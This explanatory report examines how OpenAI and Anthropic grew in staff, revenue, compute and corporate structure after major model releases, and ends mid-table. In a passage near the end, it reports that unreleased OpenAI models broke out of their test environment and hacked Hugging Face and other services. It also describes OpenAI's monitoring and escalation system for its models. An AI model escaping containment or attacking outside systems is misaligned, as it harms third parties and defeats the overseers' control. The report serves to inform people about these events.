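# How large leading AI laboratories grow after a major model, and what this means for concentration

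## What counts as a large AI laboratory and how its size is measured

A leading AI laboratory, or frontier AI developer, is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models that match or come close to the best available. A general-purpose model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text, code and images and can do many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. The best-known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

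Some of these organisations were small until recently. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and OpenAI had 375 that February, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The established technology companies are much larger. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported 198,933 employees on 30 June 2026. Microsoft had about 228,000 in 2025, and Amazon about 1.56 million.

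A major model is one that clearly raises what its developer can do or sell. After building one, a laboratory might remain a research group of hundreds, become a company of thousands, or go on to employ tens or hundreds of thousands. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both reached the thousands. How much further they grow matters for the concentration of the industry, which is the degree to which a few firms hold most of its sales, computing power, talent or leading models.

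### What a laboratory does

A laboratory's work falls into research, training, serving and selling, and each uses people, computing power and money in different proportions.

In research, staff look for better ways to build models by training small trial models with and without a proposed change and comparing the results. This work requires scarce specialists and a steady supply of AI chips. In training, engineers use the chosen method to produce the full-size model, running many thousands of chips for weeks or months. This stage involves few people relative to the money spent.

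Serving, or inference, means running the finished model each time a user sends a request, so its cost rises with use. ChatGPT was handling over three billion messages a day in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Selling depends far more on people, such as sales staff, lawyers, support staff, and engineers who help large customers use the product. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic had nearly 2,000 customers paying at least $1 million a year when it filed to go public in October 2026.

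Large AI laboratories have to raise most of their money before the revenue arrives. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), lists compute, distribution and capital as the three requirements for meeting demand, and does not include staff. A financing announcement can be expected to stress capital, but the costs set out below support that emphasis.

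### Four measures of size

"Large" can refer to any of four quantities:

- Headcount is the number of permanent employees on a stated date. It leaves out contractors, who do a good deal of the industry's work without being on the payroll.
- Spending is the money a laboratory pays out over a period, mostly for staff and compute.
- Compute is the computing power, mostly AI chips in data centres, that a laboratory uses to train and run models. Outsiders can seldom count the chips, and many laboratories rent them from cloud companies. The yearly rental bill therefore often serves as a substitute.
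- Revenue is what customers pay over a period. Young companies often quote run-rate revenue instead, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.

A firm can be large by one of these measures and small by another. The table compares OpenAI in 2022, before it charged for ChatGPT, with Anthropic in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's financial figures are sample entries from *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), and its costs are the company's own projections for the year. Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

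| | OpenAI, 2022 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 375 (February 2023) | about 5,300 (30 September 2026) |
| Staff costs | $89 million | $3.15 billion |
| Compute costs | $416 million, including data | $8.95 billion, including other infrastructure |
| Revenue | $28 million | $16.29 billion |

In 2022, OpenAI had few staff and very little revenue, but it expected to spend more than half a billion dollars. It planned to spend nearly five times as much on computing and data as on staff. In 2026, Anthropic was far larger by all these measures, and compute still cost it almost three times as much as staff, even with pay in shares included in the staff figure.

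How much larger Alphabet is than Anthropic depends on the measure. Alphabet's workforce in June 2026 was about 38 times Anthropic's three months later, but its second-quarter revenue of $119.8 billion was only about ten times Anthropic's $11.6 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took the Anthropic figure from the filing.

Another measure of size is the compute a company has promised to buy, which is hard to total. Fried's article put Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion. Parekh and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both put them at roughly $800 billion using the same filing. The difference may lie in which contracts each total includes. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, for example, could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. The $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in six months is a better measure of how much compute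 it uses today than either total.

A laboratory's annualised revenue can depend on the period used to calculate it. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports revenue of $10 billion for July to September, which is $40 billion a year when multiplied by four. Both figures can be right. Revenue in that quarter was nearly 50% higher than in the previous one, and if it was still rising in September, a rate based on the latest sales would exceed one based on all three months.

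Revenue per employee is the usual way to show how much business a company does for its size. Fried reported $6.6 million for Anthropic, just below the $7.2 million for the chip maker Nvidia. The Anthropic figure divides revenue for the twelve months to September 2026, about $35 billion, by the headcount of 5,300 at the end of that period. Annualizing third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion instead gives about $12.7 million per employee, nearly twice as much, because the company is growing so fast. Chips also help earn the revenue, so a high figure does not measure the output of the staff alone.

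### Where headcounts come from

Company filings are the most reliable source. Firms with shares on a US stock exchange publish audited accounts every year in a filing such as Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), and Alphabet also reports its number of employees each quarter. A company must file a registration statement before it sells shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic's registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), is dated 26 October 2026 and contains far more detail about its finances than was previously public.

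Filings also have limits. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warnings that the information is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. Forms can also count employees differently. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, listed 52 people on its US tax form for 2016. That number includes everyone it employed during the calendar year, which can be more than the number employed on any one day.

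Private companies need not publish a headcount, so the press is often the best source. Sometimes an executive gives a number on the record, but more often a journalist gets it from an insider or a document. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (Republic World, 2026).

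A third source is market-research firms such as PitchBook, RocketReach and LeadIQ, which sell regular estimates for many companies, including ones that disclose nothing. Their methods are not always public, but can include collecting LinkedIn profiles, surveying companies and reading the news. Some estimates are dated only by month or year, so anyone plotting a trend has to guess the day.

These methods can produce very different numbers. An analysis from September 2025 that relied largely on market-research counts put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees. The Financial Times figure, six months later, was 2,900 lower. It is very unlikely that both figures are right, because OpenAI would have had to lose almost two-fifths of its staff in those six months while taking on more office space and preparing to hire thousands.

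The true gap was probably wider than 2,900, because the two counts refer to different dates. Press and company figures imply that OpenAI's staff was growing about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a staff of 4,500 in March 2026 would have been about 3,450 in September 2025, less than half the market-research estimate. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had also cautioned against the higher numbers. It is unclear why they were so high. Online profiles could inflate a count if former employees don't update them or if contractors list OpenAI as their employer, but this is a guess without knowing the firms' methods. Projecting the trend years ahead makes the error larger.

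### How Epoch AI counts

The most useful public collection of these figures is the AI companies database of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. It covers revenue, funding, staff, product use and compute spending. Epoch AI chooses companies that train their own models as a core business and gives priority to those near the frontier or with large sales, but has no formal criteria beyond that. In September 2025 the database held 40 staff counts and 11 records of compute spending, for seven companies.

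The counting rules come from You and colleagues. Each staff record belongs to one of four types: the full-time, permanent staff of a whole company; the full-time, permanent staff of the main AI division of a company with other businesses; the staff of a single division or role; and contractors. Each record also gives the date of the count, the date it was published, the source, and a confidence grade. "Confident" means a primary or official source with a specific figure. "Likely" means a credible secondary source, such as a news report with insider information, and "uncertain" means a weaker source or a doubtful claim. Under these rules, the count of 52 people on OpenAI's tax form is "confident", while the Financial Times count would be "likely". The database also separates the compute cost of research and training from that of serving users.

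Epoch AI uses public reports rather than proprietary databases so that anyone can check its sources. It warns against treating any single entry as completely reliable, since companies sometimes make false claims and keep their accounts differently. Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's total includes recruiters, accountants and support staff, while the people who do those jobs for Google DeepMind may work elsewhere in Google and be left out of a count of AI staff. Laboratories also outsource different work, so two with the same headcount may be paying for very different amounts of labour.

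A headcount in today's news may also be several months old, as Epoch AI points out in its notes on revenue per employee. When revenue figures were newer than staff figures, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept hiring at their average pace over the previous six months. This assumption is reasonable, but the resulting headcounts should be treated as estimates rather than counts.

A filing or an on-the-record company statement is better evidence than a press report, and a press report is better evidence than a market-research estimate. Companies face legal consequences for false statements to investors, and a journalist can at least ask an insider what a number covers. Readers cannot check an estimate for mistakes if its method is undisclosed. Market-research figures are still useful where nothing else exists, provided their date and source are included.

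### Which laboratories to compare

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases of growth, because both started as independent research groups and had to build their own sales, legal and support departments. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ because a larger company can supply some of those functions. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a leading model, DeepSeek-R1, with a small staff. Including DeepSeek and several other laboratories that have stayed small keeps the comparison from covering only firms that grew.

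This report measures each laboratory's growth from the release of a major model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4. It compares laboratories by their headcount before and after the release, their structure (who owns and controls them and how they divide the work), their revenue and funding, and their compute.

Growth after a release does not prove that the model caused it. During 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300. But Pasricha also reported that Cohere, which had raised $435 million against OpenAI's $11 billion, grew from 150 to 275. Investors were putting money into the whole field that year, and the leading laboratories would probably have done some of their hiring even with weaker models.

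## OpenAI: from a research group to a company of thousands

OpenAI's history helps to partly separate the effect of a model on a laboratory's growth from that of a product. The company released GPT-3, its first major model, in June 2020 and sold access to it mainly to software developers. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chat program that anyone could use. Hiring should have sped up after the first release if a strong model is enough to make a laboratory grow, and after the second if growth depends more on a popular product.

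### Headcount since 2018

Employee counts from the early years are scarce. OpenAI had just over forty employees in 2018 and no clear way of making money, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The next two counts, both from 2023, come from The Information, a technology news site.

The Information also publishes charts of OpenAI's leadership, each with a headcount. The chart from 26 November 2025 listed more than 3,000 employees (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025, *OpenAI*). Four months later, the chart listed roughly 4,500 (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026, *OpenAI*), which matches the Financial Times figure from the same month. The latest chart, dated 16 July 2026, also lists roughly 4,500.

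This series has no staff count for the release of GPT-3 or ChatGPT, so the table gives estimates, which assume that OpenAI grew at a steady rate from 45 people in mid-2018 to 375 in February 2023. The growth column gives each change as a yearly rate, so "2-fold" means that the staff would double in a year.

| Date | Nearby release | Employees | Yearly growth since previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
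| 2018 | | just over 40 | | 智东西 |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | about 110 | 1.6-fold (assumed) | Estimate |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | about 340 | 1.6-fold (assumed) | Estimate |
| February 2023 | GPT-4, a month later | 375 | 1.6-fold since 2018 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | | 770 | 2.5-fold | The Information |
| 26 November 2025 | GPT-5, three months earlier | more than 3,000 | at least 2-fold | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
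| 26 March 2026 | | roughly 4,500 | at most 3.4-fold | Palazzolo and colleagues |
| 16 July 2026 | | roughly 4,500 | none shown | The Information |
| End of 2026 | | 8,000 (target) | 2.1-fold from March | Tetley |

The 3.4-fold rate for the winter of 2025–26 is probably too high, because the November figure of "more than 3,000" is a minimum and the true number may have been well above it. Over the whole period from late 2023 to March 2026, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.1-fold a year, somewhat faster than the 1.7-fold rate used earlier.

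### Did growth follow the model or the product?

OpenAI grew faster after ChatGPT. It added about 70 people a year on average between 2018 and early 2023, and then nearly 400 in about ten months. Its revenue rose even more sharply. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, revenue was only $28 million. By the end of 2023, annualised revenue had passed $1.6 billion on strong growth from ChatGPT, according to Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT was closely related to models OpenAI already sold to developers, so most of what was new in November 2022 was the product.

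This evidence has three problems. It includes no headcount between 2018 and 2023, so it can't distinguish steady growth from a burst of hiring after GPT-3 followed by a slow period. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so the 2023 hiring may have been a response to either. Hiring also rose across the field that year, as Cohere's growth showed.

Even so, OpenAI still employed only a few hundred people when it launched ChatGPT, almost two and a half years after GPT-3. It reached 3,000 within three years of the launch. This growth probably required a strong model, since ChatGPT could not have worked without one, but the model alone does not seem to have been enough.

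OpenAI's revenue has grown much faster than its staff. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, put annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, about 25 times the late-2023 figure. The staff had grown roughly sixfold by the most recent count. OpenAI needed more people to build and sell its products, but its revenue per employee is still far higher than in 2023.

### The plan for 8,000 employees

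Most of the new staff in the March 2026 hiring plan would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Tetley. OpenAI had also taken more office space in San Francisco, bringing its total in the city to over one million square feet.

Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, drawing on the same report, noted that OpenAI would have to add about 12 people a day to meet the target. That is nearly three times its average daily increase since late 2023. But its percentage growth rate would stay about the same. Going from 4,500 to 8,000 people in just over nine months is equivalent to growing about 2.1-fold a year, which was also the average for the previous two years.

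The hiring was reportedly a response to competition from Google, which was gaining everyday chatbot users, and Anthropic, which was gaining business customers, according to Business Chief. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) linked the hiring to a push to sell to businesses, and cited card-payment data suggesting that OpenAI had been losing business customers to Anthropic. The jobs on the list fit this explanation, because a large company usually expects a sales team, a negotiated contract and help with installation, whereas an individual can subscribe to ChatGPT without speaking to anyone.

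OpenAI's senior hires fit this pattern too. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, listed the head of marketing at ServiceNow, a business-software company, and the leader of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes. The list also included a prominent AI researcher from Meta and the creator of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, so OpenAI was still competing for technical staff.

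OpenAI had planned to add thousands of people in 2026, including researchers and engineers. AI agents were becoming a routine part of its research that year, and by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, according to OpenAI. The plan does not fit easily with the idea that AI tools will soon let laboratories stop hiring.

It is not clear whether OpenAI met the target. If hiring had gone to plan, the company would have had about 5,900 employees by mid-July. The Information's July chart showed roughly 4,500, but that number may have been out of date, because the notes beside it described Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, as spending most of his time writing code, although he had taken over the whole product organisation in April. If the July count was right, OpenAI would have needed to add about 21 people a day for the rest of the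 year to reach the target. According to *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from the job-alert service FirstIn, OpenAI's job board had 749 open roles on 21 August, although one listing can lead to several hires.

Two market-research estimates of OpenAI's headcount differ widely and show signs of error, so neither is a good reason to set aside the press figures. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 employees for June 2026, which would mean that OpenAI had passed its target six months early. It also classes the organisation as a financial services company and gives it 2,811 employees in 2023, more than three times the press count for late that year. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) gives 2,659 for April, which would mean that OpenAI had shrunk, but it appears to list 5,012 people in New York alone, almost twice its total for the whole company.

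### Revenue and spending in 2025

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Revenue beat the company's $10 billion target, but OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned.

| 2025 | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | about $19 billion | 56% |
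| Sales and marketing | close to $6 billion | about 18% |
| Everything else, including running the models | about $9 billion | about 26% |
| Total spending | $34 billion | |
| Revenue | $13 billion | |

These categories do not show how much went to staff. Research and development includes both researchers' pay and the chips they use, and sales and marketing includes both salaries and advertising.

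The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary give a rough idea of what an employee costs. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported an average of 110 employees and total staff costs of £258 million. Most of that was shares. Employees received £168 million in shares and £87 million in salaries, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian report. The average cost per employee was about £2.3 million, up from £1.1 million a year earlier.

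If each of OpenAI's staff cost about $3 million in 2025, 3,000 people would have cost about $9 billion, or just over a quarter of its spending. This is only an illustration, because the London office may have an unusually large share of highly paid researchers and the company's average headcount that year is uncertain. Unlike bills for computing power, pay in shares does not use up cash, so staff probably made up a smaller share of the money OpenAI had to raise than of its spending.

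Investors covered the gap between revenue and spending. OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026, which grew to $122 billion by the time it closed, at a valuation of $852 billion. Stan described it as the largest private fundraising on record. OpenAI had 4,500 employees, so the round raised about $27 million per employee, far more than the company could have needed for their pay.

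### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's legal form changed as its need for money grew. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that relied on donations. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so OpenAI could offer investors nothing in return for the large sums that training required. In March 2019 it therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

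In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large shareholding and the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The new form removed the cap on profits and made it easier to sell shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a US stock-market listing, according to *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (The Straits Times, 2026).

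The first of these changes came more than a year before GPT-3, when OpenAI probably had fewer than 100 employees. It had no major model or product to sell, but it was already seeking more capital than donations could supply, to pay for compute. Its staff grew large only after GPT-3.

### Building a commercial organisation

In 2018 OpenAI had no one to manage its finances. Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, asked Brad Lightcap, an investor he knew, to help find someone. Lightcap interviewed more than 20 people, none of whom wanted the job, and then took it himself, according to 智东西.

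After ChatGPT's success, Lightcap became chief operating officer and built the company's commercial side. The go-to-market team, which covers sales, customer support, developer relations and partnerships, grew from 50 people to more than 700. Lightcap also led the opening of offices in Brazil, India, Australia and Japan. The 700 figure has no exact date, but it would be almost a quarter of a staff of 3,000 or about a sixth of a staff of 4,500, so most of OpenAI's growth happened outside this team in either case.

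By August 2025 OpenAI had become too broad for one person to run. Altman said of its various businesses, "I can't run four companies," according to a Verge newsletter reproduced by techyes. He kept direct charge of research, computing power and consumer devices. Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery-delivery company Instacart and Facebook's main app, took over what Altman called the "big consumer tech" part. The heads of research and safety continued to report to Altman, while Simo was expected to oversee Lightcap and other business leaders.

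Simo brought in experienced managers from large technology companies. Denise Dresser, the former chief executive of the workplace-messaging company Slack, became chief revenue officer, and a former head of advertising at Meta joined to sell advertisements. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, began reporting to Simo rather than to Altman, though finance chiefs normally report to the head of the company. The Information, as cited by 智东西, reported that some employees thought power was moving from the research teams to the product teams.

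Early in 2026, the Financial Times article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reported that OpenAI had refused some researchers the staff and computing power they wanted because ChatGPT took priority. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued in the article that this could be sound business, because OpenAI's advantage now lay more in the hundreds of millions of people who were used to ChatGPT than in having the best model.

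OpenAI also closed or reduced projects outside its main business. It shut down the app for Sora, its video generator, and cut back work on devices and a web browser. A science team of about ten people joined the group behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left in April 2026 and wrote in a farewell letter that a research laboratory needs variety to thrive in the long run. Peebles had a personal stake in this, but a company that concentrates on its best-selling products may well miss a discovery that would have led to its next successful product.

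Despite this narrowing, OpenAI was still working on custom chips, large data centres, consumer devices and humanoid robots in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, which drew on an interview in TIME. Each of these needs specialists whom a company that only trained models would not have to employ.

A laboratory can also gain staff and products by buying other companies. OpenAI bought the startups Software Applications and Neptune in 2025. In March 2026 it announced deals for Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI agents, and Astral, which makes tools for programmers, according to Tetley. In April it bought TBPN, a technology podcast, and made the founders communications advisers. These companies were small and probably added few people compared with ordinary hiring, but the purchases show how far OpenAI's activities had spread beyond research.

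OpenAI slowed its plans to develop its own data centres, shelving an expansion in Texas and a site in Britain, and rented more servers from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and other suppliers. Three leaders of its data-centre programme left for Meta in April 2026. When a laboratory rents servers, the supplier employs many of the people who build and operate them, so the laboratory's headcount can stay low while its use of computing power grows.

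### The departures of 2026

Many of the people who had built the commercial organisation left within months. 智东西 counted at least 11 senior executives and project leaders who left between April and mid-July 2026, from areas including business products, data centres, chips, video and safety. *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (Hinchliffe, 2026) noted that OpenAI had recruited many experienced women as it turned from a research organisation into a commercial one, and that almost all of them had left two years later.

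The changes began in April, when Simo took medical leave. Brockman took charge of products, while Friar, Dresser and the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, divided business and operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Lightcap moved to a new joint venture with private equity firms, set up to install OpenAI's products in the companies those firms owned. Simo stepped down permanently in July.

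In August, Dresser and Lightcap announced they were leaving. Dresser had been chief revenue officer for less than a year and had also been covering for Simo and Lightcap, according to Axios's *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). OpenAI replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, president of the cybersecurity company Wiz. By then Brockman ran almost all of the commercial operation as well as products, and reported only to Altman.

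People close to the company told Axios that the departures were strategic and a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). They also said that Brockman wanted a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Parekh similarly interpreted the changes as a deliberate move towards a company with a single operating head, fewer layers of decision-making and fewer high salaries before a listing.

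These accounts explain only part of what happened. Simo left for health reasons, and some project leaders left after OpenAI cut their projects. Anonymous sources inside OpenAI also have reason to present departures as planned, because the company is preparing to sell shares. OpenAI clearly changed its management structure twice in about a year, first dividing the company between Altman and Simo and then putting much of it under Brockman. Such changes are a drawback of rapid growth that headcounts do not measure, since each new leader has to learn the job and staff have to adjust to new priorities.

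OpenAI's leaders also disagreed over how fast to spend. Friar worried about Altman's plan to spend $600 billion over five years and doubted that OpenAI would be ready to list in 2026, according to reports that 智东西 collected. By late August, the company was aiming to list in 2027, as Parekh noted.

### A pause in training and a shift towards safety

OpenAI was also reorganising its safety teams at the same time. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) In July 2026 it merged its safety group into the research organisation, and Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left.

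In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. A spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported the denial but noted that assigning the work to senior staff in other teams was what the newspaper had described. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about what "disbanded" means. Without staff numbers for the teams before and after, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was doing less of this work or had only moved it.

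An accident then forced OpenAI to make safety a higher priority. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), that policy had committed the company to pausing development at this level.

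OpenAI set out its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other research jobs involving Astra could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Work on products continued, and smaller training runs went ahead. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety concerns.

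The company also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the activity if they cannot.

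*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the change as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI did not publish how many people it reassigned, but it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model use it covers. If this ratio holds, the compute needed for monitoring will rise with OpenAI's total computing, not with its headcount. Most of the checking is automatic, so a laboratory could expand it greatly without hiring many more people, although staff still have to build the system and respond to alerts.

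Some of the extra scrutiny came from people OpenAI did not employ. In November it began letting staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A month earlier OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. They disputed the company's account of the dismissals in a public letter, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

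By December commercial pressure was increasing again. OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes. The company was asking employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). Its revenue target for 2027 was $105 billion, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Presse* (2026). That is more than twice OpenAI's November pace of about $50 billion a year.

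## Anthropic: what its stock-market filing shows about growth

Anthropic's growth is easier to measure than OpenAI's because Anthropic's stock-market filing contains detailed accounts. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in San Francisco in 2021, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now its president. It sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and software developers.

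The best evidence on Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later. The accounts in the first version ended on 30 June. Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment added figures for July to September. Auditors had not checked these figures.

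### Headcount since the founding

The filing gives staff counts for the end of 2024 and for 30 September 2026. The 2023 counts come from press reports, and the September 2025 count is an estimate, explained below the table.

| Date | Nearby release | Employees | Yearly growth since previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | 7 co-founders | | Company history |
| Start of 2023 | First Claude model, that March | 85 | | Pasricha |
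| Late 2023 | | about 300 | 3.5-fold | Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier that year | about 940 | 3.1-fold | EconoTimes |
| 30 September 2025 | Claude Code, that May | about 2,000 | 2.7-fold | Estimate |
| 30 September 2026 | | about 5,300 | 2.7-fold | EconoTimes |

Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold in the 21 months between the two counts in the filing, or about 2.7-fold a year. The company added an average of about seven people a day. It grew faster than OpenAI, whose staff grew about 2.1-fold a year between late 2023 and March 2026, but Anthropic started from a smaller base.

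The headcount estimate for September 2025 uses revenue per employee, which was $1.4 million for the twelve months to the end of that month. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.38 billion in the third quarter. Revenue for the last quarter of 2024 is missing, but it was probably below $0.58 billion, the quarterly average for the first half of 2025. The twelve-month total would then be between $2.5 billion and $3.1 billion, and dividing by $1.4 million gives between 1,800 and 2,200 employees.

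Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, gives a much lower count of 1,097 employees for 2025 and describes this as a 471% increase since 2022. That would mean about 190 employees in 2022, more than twice the number Pasricha reported for the start of 2023. The 1,097 could be right for early 2025, but the implied 2022 figure looks wrong.

### Did Claude Code speed up hiring?

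Claude Code is an AI agent for programmers. A user describes a change to a program, and Claude reads the code, edits it, runs tests and fixes its mistakes. Anthropic released a preview in February 2025 and a full version in May. An agent like this calls the model many times for a single request, so one programmer can use far more computing, and pay far more, than a person asking a chatbot questions.

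Revenue rose sharply after the full release. Anthropic took in more revenue from July to September 2025 than in the entire first half of that year. It also added more employees each month, rising from about 50 a month in 2024 to roughly 120 in the first nine months of 2025 and about 275 in the year after that.

The percentage growth rate did not rise, however. Anthropic's staff more than tripled in both 2023 and 2024, before Claude Code existed, and then grew about 2.7-fold a year. A company that grows at a steady percentage hires more people each year, so the larger monthly numbers don't show that Claude Code caused a burst of hiring. Claude Code's success may instead have allowed Anthropic to keep growing at nearly the same rate when it was already large, which most companies cannot do.

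Claude Code was also only one of many releases. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic attributed its revenue growth to a series of model and product launches. Better models improved every product at once. As with OpenAI, the headcounts are too far apart in time to match hiring to any single release.

### "Talent density" and what followed

In November 2024 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had chosen to hire more slowly to maintain the quality of its staff. The company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said, as quoted by Contrary Research, meaning that the share of employees who are exceptionally able matters more than the total amount of ability in the company. By this reasoning, 100 excellent people can achieve more than a company of 1,000 that includes 200 excellent people, because the larger group spends more time on management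 and on correcting poor decisions. Amodei said that Anthropic had favoured senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast.

Anthropic's headcount growth did slow, but only briefly. Amodei gave a figure of 950 in November 2024, and the filing gives roughly 940 for the end of December, which suggests that headcount hardly changed in the last weeks of the year. It then doubled in about nine months. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than the 4,500 employees most recently reported in the press for OpenAI, although OpenAI may have grown since that report.

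Anthropic could have grown without lowering its standards. A company that becomes famous and pays very well attracts more strong applicants, so it can hire more of them while rejecting the same proportion of applicants. Anthropic also needed lawyers, accountants, and sales and support staff as it grew, and Amodei's remark about physicists hardly applies to those jobs.

Evidence that could settle the question, such as the share of applicants who receive offers or how well new employees perform, is not public. But hiring this quickly would make high standards difficult to maintain. At most 940 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September 2026 could have been there at the end of 2024, so at least 82% had worked there for less than two years. Many of the people who choose and train new employees must be fairly new themselves. Anthropic grew this much despite Amodei's preference for a small, able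 staff.

### What the staff cost

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. This means that the costs of running the business, excluding interest, tax and changes in the value of investments, exceeded revenue by that amount. Revenue was $16.29 billion, so these costs were about $17 billion. Just over half went on compute and infrastructure, and just under a fifth on staff.

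| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
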